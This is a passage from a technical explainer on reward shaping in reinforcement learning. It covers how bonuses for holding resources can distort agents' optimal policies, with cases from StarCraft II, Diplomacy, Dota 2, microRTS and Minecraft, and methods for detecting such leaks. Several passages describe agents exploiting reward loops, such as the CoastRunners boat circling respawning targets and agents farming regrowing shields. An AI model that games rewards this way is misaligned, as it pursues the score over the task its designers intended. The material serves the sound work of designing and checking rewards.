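| Steps kept | Coins | Discounted value of cW | Discounted value of c ln(1 + W) |
|---|---|---|---|
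| 0 | 8 | 8c | 2.20c |
| 100 | 58 | 21.2c | 1.49c |
| 500 | 160,000 | 1,049c | 0.08c |
| 1,000 | 3.2 billion | 138,000c | 0.0009c |

A potential proportional to wealth is safe only if wealth grows by less than 1/γ − 1 per step. This limit is about 11 per cent at γ = 0.9 but only about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, so making an agent more patient by raising γ can turn a safe bonus into one that rewards holding wealth.

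Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode also restores the guarantee, but the final deduction can be as disruptive as the one in PBIM. After 500 steps, the deduction would be about 160,000c.

Using a logarithm doesn't make a change bonus safe, because the bonus c[ln(1 + W′) − ln(1 + W)] still contains a level bonus of (1 − γ)c ln(1 + W′). In the original eight-coin environment, without interest, spending the coins reduces the agent's reward by c ln 9, or about 2.20c, so hoarding is optimal when c is above about 4.55.

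### The Blizzard score in StarCraft II

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and the game company Blizzard released a research environment based on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals and gas, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes two rewards. The first, which the researchers regard as the real objective, is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second is the change in the Blizzard score, a running total of the player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings, including those under construction. The score rises when workers mine resources, falls when the player loses units or buildings, and stays the same when the player spends minerals on a soldier.

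The second reward is therefore a change bonus, but it defines holdings so broadly that buying something doesn't reduce them. An agent trained on it has no direct reason to save minerals instead of building an army. But it has a reason to avoid battle, because losing soldiers lowers its score and destroying the enemy's buildings doesn't raise it. Winning also ends the game and stops the mining, so an agent that could win after 10 minutes might get a higher score by mining safely until the time limit.

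Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against the easiest built-in opponent in games limited to 30 minutes. Most agents trained on the score kept their original workers mining and built nothing else. Neither these agents nor those trained on wins and losses won a game. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings out of the enemy's reach until time ran out.

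This is weaker evidence of a holdings leak than it may seem. The score replaced the win-loss reward rather than adding to it, so the experiment doesn't show what weight would change the optimal policy. The agents also did poorly on the score itself, since building more workers would have brought in more minerals. In a smaller game that rewarded collecting resources, a professional player averaged 7,566 and the best agent averaged 3,978. Only the best of the agents learned to build extra workers. So their passivity in the full game was at least partly a failure to learn.

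A year later, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained agents that could win. They found that a higher Blizzard score did not always go with a higher winning rate, especially against weak opponents. They suggest that an agent trying to raise its score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy's base and lose its best opportunity to win. This explanation fits the incentives of the score, but their evidence comes from comparing winning rates during training, not from counting missed attacks.

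Their own most successful reward also depended on holdings. It combined the result of the game and a time penalty with immediate rewards based on the numbers of workers, buildings and soldiers. Their best agent won 93 per cent of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Agents trained only on wins and losses did well against weak opponents but relatively poorly against this one. Rewards for holdings can therefore help agents learn to win, and a time penalty works against the incentive to prolong the game. The comparison doesn't show whether these rewards changed the optimal policy.

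### Supply centres in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained agents on a version without messages between players. Their reward was the average of two parts. The first, a change bonus, was 1 for each supply centre gained and −1 for each one lost. The second was 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, a share of those points proportional to the player's centres.

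The second reward already includes payment for final holdings. If the surviving players control all 34 centres when they agree to a draw, each centre is worth one point. Without discounting, the change bonus adds the same amount again for each centre, so it doesn't change how a player ranks possible draws.

The change bonus can alter the choice between a draw and a defeat. Under the final reward alone, a player who draws with 5 centres gets 5 points, while one who holds 16 centres when a rival wins gets nothing. The experiment used equal weights for the bonus and the final reward, so the averages are (5 + 5)/2 = 5 for the draw and (16 + 0)/2 = 8 for the defeat, before subtracting the same amount from both for the player's starting centres. The player therefore does better to lose with 16 centres than to draw with 5. For this pair of outcomes, the order changes when the bonus has more than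 about 0.45 times the weight of the final reward.

Some Diplomacy players use a different scoring system, which divides the points for a draw equally among the survivors. If that is the base reward, extra centres add nothing to a player's score in a draw, and the same change bonus would also give a player a reason to take centres from its partners just before agreeing to a draw.

Paquette and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human players, then used the reward to train it further. When one further-trained agent played against six copies of the imitation agent, it won 14.0 per cent of its games. When one imitation agent played against six copies of the further-trained agent, it won 6.2 per cent. But the further-trained agents cooperated less effectively. Of their orders supporting other powers, 5.3 per cent were decisive, compared with 10.2 per cent for the imitation agents. The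 researchers relate this to the known difficulty of learning cooperation with this type of algorithm. The reward for taking centres may also have contributed, but testing this would require agents trained on the final reward alone.

### Money as the task

In some simulated economies, money is part of the base reward. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study taxation, agents gather materials, trade and build houses for coins. Each agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with the work it does, and its reward at each step is the change in its utility.

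Without discounting, these rewards add up to final utility minus initial utility, so the agents are rewarded for their final holdings. This isn't a holdings leak, because the designers chose utility as the agents' objective. It also doesn't have to lead to endless accumulation. Suppose utility is 2√coins minus 0.25 for each step of work, and each step earns one coin. Before subtracting the 0.25 for work, the sixteenth coin adds about 0.254 to utility and the seventeenth about 0.246, so the agent stops at 16 coins.

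Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs published in 2025, also treats money as the objective. A language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock. In a later version, only the bank balance counts. Buying stock on the last day therefore lowers the score in the later version but leaves it unchanged in the first, if the stock is valued at its purchase price.

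A developer might train an agent for such a task by rewarding daily changes in its balance. With discounting, this objective would differ from maximising the final balance. At γ = 0.99, a gain on the last day of a year is worth only 2.6 per cent as much as an equal gain on the first. The agent would therefore prefer 100 dollars on the first day to 3,000 on the last, and could finish the year with much less money than a business run to maximise its final balance.

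## Bonuses for gains that are never taken back

A one-sided bonus rewards an agent when its holdings rise and takes nothing away when they fall:

F(s, a, s′) = c × max(0, W′ − W).

A bonus given only for gains removes the main fault of a change bonus, which is that the agent loses c for every coin it spends. In the eight-coin environment, neither "Spend" nor "Keep" adds any coins, so neither earns a bonus and spending at once is optimal for every c. If the agent can also work for one more coin at each step, working forever is worth 10c, which exceeds the 10 from buying the project immediately only when c is above 1.

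But the total bonus now depends on the agent's gross income, which is everything it takes in, including what it doesn't keep. An agent can raise its gross income without becoming richer by giving up coins and getting them back. A one-sided bonus therefore encourages the agent to acquire and turn over coins instead of hoarding them.

### Trading the same coins back and forth

Suppose the agent can swap its 8 coins for goods and later swap the goods back for 8 coins, and that W counts only coins. Buying the goods earns no bonus and selling them earns 8c. An agent that repeats the cycle forever earns 8c every second step, for a total of

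8c × 0.9 + 8c × 0.9³ + … = 8c × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 37.9c.

This is more than the project's 10 when c is above about 0.264. The agent then trades forever and never buys the project, although each cycle leaves it as rich as before. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited the same kind of bonus.

The table gives the critical coefficients for the three kinds of bonus.

| What the agent can do besides "Spend" and "Keep" | Level bonus | Change bonus | One-sided bonus |
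|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 1.25 | none |
| Work for one coin per step | 0.056 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Trade coins for goods and back | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.264 |

The agent can collect these bonuses even if each trade loses coins. If it gets back only seven-eighths of what it paid, its sales earn bonuses of 7c, then about 6.1c, and so on, for a discounted total of about 21.6c. Trading is then better than buying the project when c is above about 0.46, even though the agent has only about 2 coins left after ten cycles.

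Counting the goods in W at their purchase price closes this loop, because a swap no longer changes W, but valuing them at market prices creates another. If the price of a good alternates between 4 and 10, an agent that holds one unit earns a bonus of 6c every second step. If an agent holds 100 shares whose price moves up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, it earns 50c half the time and nothing otherwise, or 25c per step on average. Under random prices, a one-sided bonus for wealth therefore acts like a level bonus for risky assets. This bonus is the reverse of Spooner and Savani's one-sided deduction from a market maker's gains.

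An experimenter can make a one-sided bonus safe by keeping a running total, E, of all the coins the agent has taken in during the episode. The bonus is then c(E′ − E), a change bonus on a quantity that never falls. Replacing it with γcE′ − cE and setting the potential, cE, to zero at the end of the episode makes it potential-based. The first sale of goods then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 8c = 7.2c, and buying the project on the next step gives a bonus of −8c. Discounted to the start, the two bonuses sum to 0.9 × 7.2c − 0.81 × 8c = 0. As with prices and subgoal counts, the agent should be able to observe E.

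### Loops that trained agents have found

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of agents repeating a rewarded event. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for teams of agents, the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

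In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after being hit. An agent trained on the score circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of progressing.

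In the last two cases, as with the Blizzard score, the game score replaced the real objective instead of adding to it. Both cases still show that learners can find such loops. Dharna and colleagues point out that whether a loop exists depends on the environment as well as the reward. If the targets in CoastRunners had never reappeared, the same points would have led the boat along the course.

### Gold in Dota 2

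The best-known agent trained with a one-sided bonus for money is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. Heroes collect gold from a constant stream of computer-controlled creatures and spend it on items that make them stronger.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), a hero earned a reward of 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and kept this reward even if it later spent or lost the gold. It earned another 0.0006 per unit spent on items without using the courier, which carries purchases from the shop. Winning the game earned 5.

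At the start of a game, 1,000 gold was therefore worth 6 to the hero that gained it, while a win was worth 5 to each of the five heroes. For the team as a whole, a win was worth 25, as much as about 4,170 gold. The designers also subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy hero and 0.16 for landing the final blow on a creature, because the gold and experience from these events already earned such a large reward.

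Three adjustments changed what the gold was worth. The first, team spirit, mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average. With full sharing, 1,000 gold earned by one hero gave each of the five heroes a reward of 1.2. The team's combined reward for gold stayed the same, but a hero no longer had a reason to take gold that a teammate could use better. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted full sharing but used less of it early in training, when individual rewards gave clearer feedback.

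The second adjustment subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward, so equal income on both sides cancelled out and the bonus rewarded earning more than the opponents. A team could benefit by preventing its opponents from earning gold, but not by making them lose gold they already had, because losing gold did not reduce the opponents' reward.

The third multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so without this scaling most of the reward would have come from the late game, and the agents would have learned too little about the opening.

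The scaling also weakened any incentive to delay a win to collect more gold. In the baseline for their smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues used a discount factor with a horizon of 180 seconds, so delaying a certain win reduces each hero's discounted reward by about 5/180, or 0.028, per second. The last column shows how much more gold per minute than its opponents a hero would have to earn to offset this loss, counting only the rewards for gold and winning.

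| Minutes played | Reward for 1,000 gold | Income lead needed per hero (gold per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.60 | 460 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 770 |
| 30 | 1.30 | 1,290 |
| 45 | 0.60 | 2,770 |

A full game lasts about 45 minutes, so the incentive to delay is weakest when a team is most likely to be able to win. But it never disappears, and none of the adjustments makes the bonus potential-based. Berner and colleagues say they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, "though the guarantees therein do not apply here".

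### What winning shows about the bonus

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. A bonus without a guarantee can therefore help produce excellent play. The second game against OG took less than 21 minutes, which gives no sign that the agent was prolonging games for gold.

But strong play doesn't show that the bonus left the optimal policy unchanged. A policy can beat every available opponent without being optimal for the reward either with or without the bonus. A team could also collect twice as much gold as it needed without losing more games, so its win rate would be the same. And the learned policy had limited control over its money, because a script determined which items each hero bought and in what order. An agent that chose its own purchases might have found ways to exploit the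 bonuses for gaining and spending gold.

A fairer test would compare agents trained with and without the bonuses. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game. On their skill scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat OG scores 254. The agent reached 155 but needed far more experience than one trained with the full reward. It seemed weaker in the opening and had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

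This experiment shows how much the bonuses helped learning, but not whether they changed which policy is optimal. The agent without them was still much weaker than the final version, so differences in its style of play may reflect its lack of skill. It also had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds, which could affect its play regardless of the bonuses.

### Harvesting rewards in microRTS

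The effects are easier to see in microRTS, a simplified strategy game in which workers harvest resources that the player spends on barracks and soldiers. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to produce as many combat units as possible, with a base reward of 1 per unit. The shaped reward was 7 per unit, plus 1 for each building, 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for returning it to base. Spending resources did not reduce the reward.

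Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before they built any soldiers. The shaped reward probably doesn't make this apparent hoarding optimal. An agent could give only one order at a time, and it earned 7 for an order to produce a soldier but only 1 for an order to harvest. Once it had barracks and enough resources, it would have done better to start producing soldiers. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the agents learned to harvest first because those rewards were easy to find, and looked for others only when the resources ran out.

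In a second task, the agent had to defeat an opponent that acted mostly at random. Here the shaped reward does change the optimum. Winning earned 5, less than the 7 for producing a single combat unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can win now does better to produce another combat unit first if it can still win within 87 steps, since 0.99⁸⁷ × (7 + 5) is slightly more than 5. In Huang and Ontañón's example, an agent trained on the shaped reward still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps.

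Their remedy, action guidance, resembles the two-learner method of Cipollone and colleagues. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward and at first chooses 95 per cent of the actions. The main agent learns only from the base reward and gradually takes over choosing them. The table gives average base rewards over ten runs. Both versions of action guidance in the table skip updates from experience that contains no base reward.

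| Training | Combat units produced | Result against the opponent (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, quick handover | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Action guidance, slow handover | 6.96 | 0.52 |

With a quick handover, the main agent learned to harvest and produce soldiers at the same time. In the example shown, it had three soldiers by step 890, while an agent trained on the shaped reward took until step 1,410. The total number of soldiers was almost the same, so an experimenter looking only at the undiscounted base reward would have missed the delay. In the harder task, the slow handover did best, but its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.35).

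Later microRTS agents have kept one-sided rewards and played well. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) gave agents 10 for a win, 1 per resource harvested and 4 per combat unit. They acknowledge that an agent can earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning, but they did not make the reward for winning much larger because large rewards seemed to hurt learning. They chose their best training runs by game results alone, and on a single map their best agent could defeat every competition program they tested. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) also reward resource collection when training the part of their system that controls the units. A separate part chooses the strategy and learns only from whether the agent wins, so the resource rewards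 affect its choices only through how the units play.

### Milestones and caps

Designers can prevent endless loops by rewarding each event only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives its generated reward functions a memory that lasts one episode, so they can record which bonuses the agent has already received. But it also notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which path the agent prefers.

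Suppose the eight-coin agent can visit a market before buying the project, and its first visit earns a bonus of 2. The visit delays the project by one step, so this path is worth 2 + 9 = 11, compared with 10 for buying at once. The agent therefore visits the market first and then buys the project.

A bonus for a milestone on the only route to the goal can't cause a detour, but it can make a bad project look worthwhile. Suppose the agent starts with 5 coins and each of the three steps of work now carries a penalty of 3. Discounted to the start, the project is worth 7.29 and the penalties total 8.13, so the agent should do nothing. A bonus of more than about 1.04 for reaching 8 coins would make the work look worthwhile.

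A cap limits the total bonus instead of the number of events. If the agent in the trade loop can earn a bonus on only 8 coins of income, one cycle uses up the allowance. Trading once and then buying the project is worth 7.2c + 8.1, which exceeds 10 when c is above about 0.264. The critical coefficient is the same as without a cap, but the agent loses 1.9 of base reward instead of all 10.

More generally, if bonuses are never negative and total at most B, the policy that is best with the bonus has a base return at most B below the best possible. If the gap were larger, the policy with the best base return would have a higher total return even if it earned no bonus.

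OpenAI used capped rewards to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. As *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) explains, the designers worked backwards from the pickaxe to estimate how much of each item a person would gather, and rewarded the agent for each item only up to that quantity.

| Item | Quantity rewarded | Reward for each |
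|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 |

Dividing the reward by the quantity kept the agent from neglecting single items, such as the crafting table, in favour of bulk materials. All the capped items together, including those not shown, were worth 24, while a diamond pickaxe was worth 8. The bound on lost base reward is therefore no help if the task is to make one pickaxe. The distortion is limited because most of the items are needed to make the pickaxe, so an agent that makes one collects most of these rewards anyway. The main exceptions are 3 spare logs, worth 0.375 in total, and the coal and torches, worth 4. The agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed the torches or used coal as fuel for smelting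 iron.

Even so, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* calls the reward function deceptive in some cases. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent gets cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving its crafting table behind, but it then has no table on which to make a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table would delay the cobblestone by a few seconds. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 20 steps per second, a three-second delay reduces the value of the cobblestone by about 6 per cent, while the stone pickaxe is worth as much as all the rewarded cobblestone. Leaving the table behind is therefore a mistake under the shaped reward too, but an agent that has not yet discovered the stone pickaxe has no reason to take the table.

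## Testing a bonus by calculation

Most holdings leaks follow from the formula of the bonus, so an experimenter can find them before training an agent. The easiest check is to read the code. If doubts remain, the experimenter can try to solve for a potential, measure how much the bonus changes the reward, or compute the optimal policies in a smaller version of the economy.

### Reading the code

The bonus should use the same discount factor as the learner. If it uses a different one, γ_b, then

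γ_bΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_b − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is potential-based. If Φ = c × coins, the rest is a level bonus with weight (γ_b − γ)c. If the bonus uses γ_b = 0.99 and the experimenter later lowers the learner's γ to 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.09c per coin at each step. Hoarding the eight coins is then optimal when c is above 0.125 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.39. If γ_b is 0.9 and γ is 0.99, the extra term is negative and penalises saving.

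Some environments repeat each action for several ticks and add up the rewards. If the code computes the bonus at every tick, an agent that holds 8 coins for four ticks gets 4 × (−0.8c) = −3.2c for a single decision, when it should get −0.8c.

The next check is which state the code uses as s′ on the last step. The potential must be zero at a true ending, and at a time limit it must match how the learner treats the limit. Some simulators reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode. If the code uses that state as s′, an agent that goes bankrupt with no coins appears to move to a state with 8 coins and receives a bonus of 0.9 × 8c − 0 = 7.2c.

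Losing resources should reverse the bonus for gaining them. An expression such as max(0, W′ − W) obviously prevents this, but later code can have the same effect. Bahrpeyma includes reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems that can affect the guarantee, and clipping is a simple example. Suppose γ = 0.99, c = 1, and the code limits every bonus to between −1 and 1. An agent that earns 8 coins one at a time collects about 7.6 in bonuses. Spending them all at once on materials should subtract 8 but subtracts only 1, so the agent can gain reward by repeatedly earning and spending coins.

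The experimenter can test a bonus based on market prices using a step in which the agent doesn't trade. If the agent holds one unit while its price falls from 10 to 4, the undiscounted bonus should be −6. A bonus of 0 means the code left out the price change.

### Solving for a potential

If a bonus is potential-based, some potential satisfies

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every possible transition. The experimenter knows F and γ, so this is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state and one equation per transition. If it has no solution, the invariance theorem gives no guarantee.

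The only unknown in the eight-coin environment is Φ, the potential of holding the coins, because the potential after spending them is zero. F is 0.9Φ − Φ for "Keep" and −Φ for "Spend". A level bonus is 8c for "Keep", which requires Φ = −80c, and zero for "Spend", which requires Φ = 0. These values of Φ differ by 80c.

| Bonus | Φ from "Keep" | Φ from "Spend" | Gap | Hoarding optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
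| Potential-based, Φ = c × coins | 8c | 8c | 0 | never |
| Level | −80c | 0 | 80c | c > 0.125 |
| Change | 0 | 8c | 8c | c > 1.25 |
| One-sided | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Fixed payment b at every step | −10b | −b | 9b | b > 1.11 |

"Keep" requires a potential equal to minus the total bonus for keeping the coins forever, and "Spend" requires one equal to minus the bonus for spending them. The gap between the two potentials is therefore the extra bonus an agent earns by hoarding, and this is the amount to compare with the project's 10.

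The last row's fixed bonus at every step is potential-based, with the same potential in every state, if the task never ends, but it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode when the task has an end.

The one-sided bonus passes only because this agent cannot acquire coins. If it can swap its coins for goods and back, the potential of holding goods becomes a second unknown. Buying gives 0 = 0.9Φ(goods) − Φ(coins), and selling gives 8c = 0.9Φ(coins) − Φ(goods). Together these require Φ(coins) to be about −37.9c, but "Spend" still requires it to be 0, so the bonus fails the test. The difference of 37.9c is the total discounted bonus the agent would collect by trading forever.

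With thousands of states, the experimenter can use least squares, which finds the potential with the smallest sum of squared errors across all the equations. If every error is zero, the bonus is potential-based. Small errors can still be unsafe, because the agent can collect them at every step. For the change bonus with c = 1, the best fit is Φ = 7.92, which leaves an error of 0.79 for "Keep" and −0.08 for "Spend". An agent that hoards forever collects a total of 0.79 ÷ 0.1 = 7.9, while one that spends collects −0.08, so the difference is again 8.

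The test also rejects bonuses that average zero over the possible next states (S′-redistribution). These bonuses are safe only while the probabilities of those states stay the same. To allow for them, the experimenter can average F and Φ(s′) over the possible next states and solve one equation for each state and action.

### Comparing paths in logged data

An experimenter who has only a record of what agents did can test a bonus by comparing its discounted totals on different paths. Jenner and colleagues show that a potential-based bonus must have the same discounted total on any two paths with the same starting state, final state and length. The lengths have to match because the total, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), depends on the number of steps, T.

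Suppose one agent with 5 coins works for a step and then keeps its coins for a step, while another agent with 5 coins does the same things in the opposite order. Both finish with 6 coins. With γ = 0.9, their discounted bonuses are as follows.

| Bonus | Work, then keep | Keep, then work |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 11.4c | 10.4c |
| Change | c | 0.9c |
| One-sided | c | 0.9c |
| Potential-based | −0.14c | −0.14c |

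Agents in a large economy rarely reach exactly the same state twice. If the simulator can save and restore its state, the experimenter can make two runs reach the same state by starting both from one saved state and swapping the order of two actions that don't affect each other.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a bonus to be potential-based. Two routes that never meet again can't fail it, even when one earns more bonus. For tasks that never end, Jenner and colleagues use the stronger condition that all endless paths from the same state must have the same discounted total.

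The bonus can also be checked over complete episodes. If the terminal potential is zero, every episode that starts in the same state s₀ must have a total bonus of −Φ(s₀), whatever its length. Logged data can show that a bonus fails, but it can't rule out a failure on transitions that no agent made.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A bonus that fails these tests may still do little damage. Several methods estimate the damage by measuring the distance between the base reward and the shaped reward, R + F. Simply subtracting one from the other is misleading, because a large potential-based bonus changes the reward values a lot without changing the optimal policies. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the comparison needs a pseudometric, a distance measure that can be zero for two different rewards.

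Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of these methods, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by converting each reward to a canonical form, which is identical for rewards that differ only by a potential:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action, all drawn from distributions the experimenter chooses. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the changes cancel. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

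Applying the formula to resource bonuses separates the leak from the harmless part. If h(s) is the agent's holdings and h̄ is their average, the canonical forms are

- level bonus: c[h(s′) − h̄]
- change bonus: (1 − γ)c[h(s′) − h̄]
- potential-based bonus, Φ = ch: 0.

The change bonus reduces to the level bonus hidden inside it.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the optimal policy for one reward loses at most

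16K‖R‖₂ × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

under the other, R. The term ‖R‖₂ measures the size of that reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution under-represents transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound can be very loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is 8 for the eight-coin environment, where the factor 16K ÷ (1 − γ) would be 1,280. The distance would have to be tiny before the bound ruled out losing the whole project.

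Because EPIC draws states independently, it also evaluates impossible transitions, such as a jump from 5 coins to 500. A hand-written bonus has a definite value there, but a reward learned from data may be badly wrong, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's own transition probabilities:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

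where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that S″ may be unable to follow S′, so the last term can still include impossible transitions. They describe an environment in which two rewards are zero on every possible transition and DARD still finds a distance between them. They also note that DARD has no proven limit on lost reward.

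Their own family of measures, STARC, removes potentials and also differences that average out over the next state. One version uses any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s).

This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout. In the eight-coin environment, let π be the policy of spending at once.

| Reward | "Spend" | "Keep" |
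|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | −1 |
| With potential-based bonus | 0 | −1 |
| With level bonus | 0 | 8c − 1 |
| With change bonus | 0 | 0.8c − 1 |

The value for "Keep" becomes positive at the critical coefficients, 0.125 and 1.25. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. When there is only one choice to make, the distance is 0 below the critical coefficient and at its maximum above it, which is 2 for Euclidean distance.

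Environments with more choices give values in between, which don't directly show whether the optimum has changed. If an agent chooses one of three projects worth 10, 5 and 4, and a bonus adds 2 to the last, the distance is about 0.20, although the first project is still best. If the projects are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, and a bonus adds 0.2 to the second, the distance is only about 0.02, although the optimum has changed. This second bonus does little harm, since the agent loses just 0.1 in base reward.

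Skalse and colleagues prove that switching to a policy with a higher shaped return loses at most a constant times the distance, with the loss measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible base returns. They also prove a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some such switch loses a large share of that gap. The constants depend on the environment, so the distance alone doesn't give the loss in coins or projects. EPIC has no comparable lower limit, because it ignores the environment's transitions. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance can have one in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, no policy is better than any other.

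Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation between distance and lost reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. An experimenter who relies on sampling should therefore also measure a bonus known to be potential-based and compare the two results.

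The choice of transitions matters even more. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with a reward that a network had learned from examples.

| Source of transitions | Distance of learned reward | Distance of Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.036 | 0.017 |
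| Expert agent | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |

Agents trained on the learned reward averaged a true return of −5.47, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. Yet Mirage looked better than the learned reward when the two were tested on random or expert transitions. A bonus that begins only above 1,000 coins could escape notice in the same way if the test data came from agents that never had more than 100. The experimenter should include states in which agents are rich, even if no agent has become rich yet.

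### Ranking whole episodes

A simpler comparison is to rank a set of episodes by their base return, rank them again with the bonus, and count the disagreements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X and Y are the numbers of pairs that tie in only one ranking, with one count for each ranking. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

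Suppose the agent has 8 coins, can work for more, and gets a level bonus with c = 0.08.

| Plan | Base return | Return with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at once | 10 | 10 |
| Work once, then spend | 9 | 9.72 |
| Keep once, then spend | 9 | 9.64 |
| Work forever | 0 | 14.4 |

The two rankings agree on two pairs of plans and disagree on three, and one pair ties only under the base reward, so the score is −1 ÷ √30, or about −0.18. Without the last plan, the score rises to 0.82 and no pair is in the wrong order, so the sample must include hoarding. The experimenter may have to script it because ordinary agents don't hoard.

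All the episodes must also begin in comparable states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking exactly when the episodes share the same distribution of starting states. With Φ = 5 × coins, an agent that starts with 5 coins and plays optimally gets 7.29 − 25 = −17.71, while one that starts with 8 gets 10 − 40 = −30. Shaping reverses their order only because the agents began with different potentials. Gleave and colleagues found that measuring the correlation between episode returns has the same weakness.

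Short clips are unsuitable for a similar reason. A clip that ends with 6 coins gets a different potential-based bonus from one that ends with 5, and neither includes the later steps that would cancel the difference.

The score can also compare a reward with a person's ranking of episodes, which helps if the experimenter isn't sure that the base reward describes the task. In one study, 11 practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at choosing rewards that produced good policies when they had access to the score. The sample was small, and the participants were choosing among rewards, not looking for leaks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the method to tuning rewards by hand and to training reward models.

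### Solving a smaller economy

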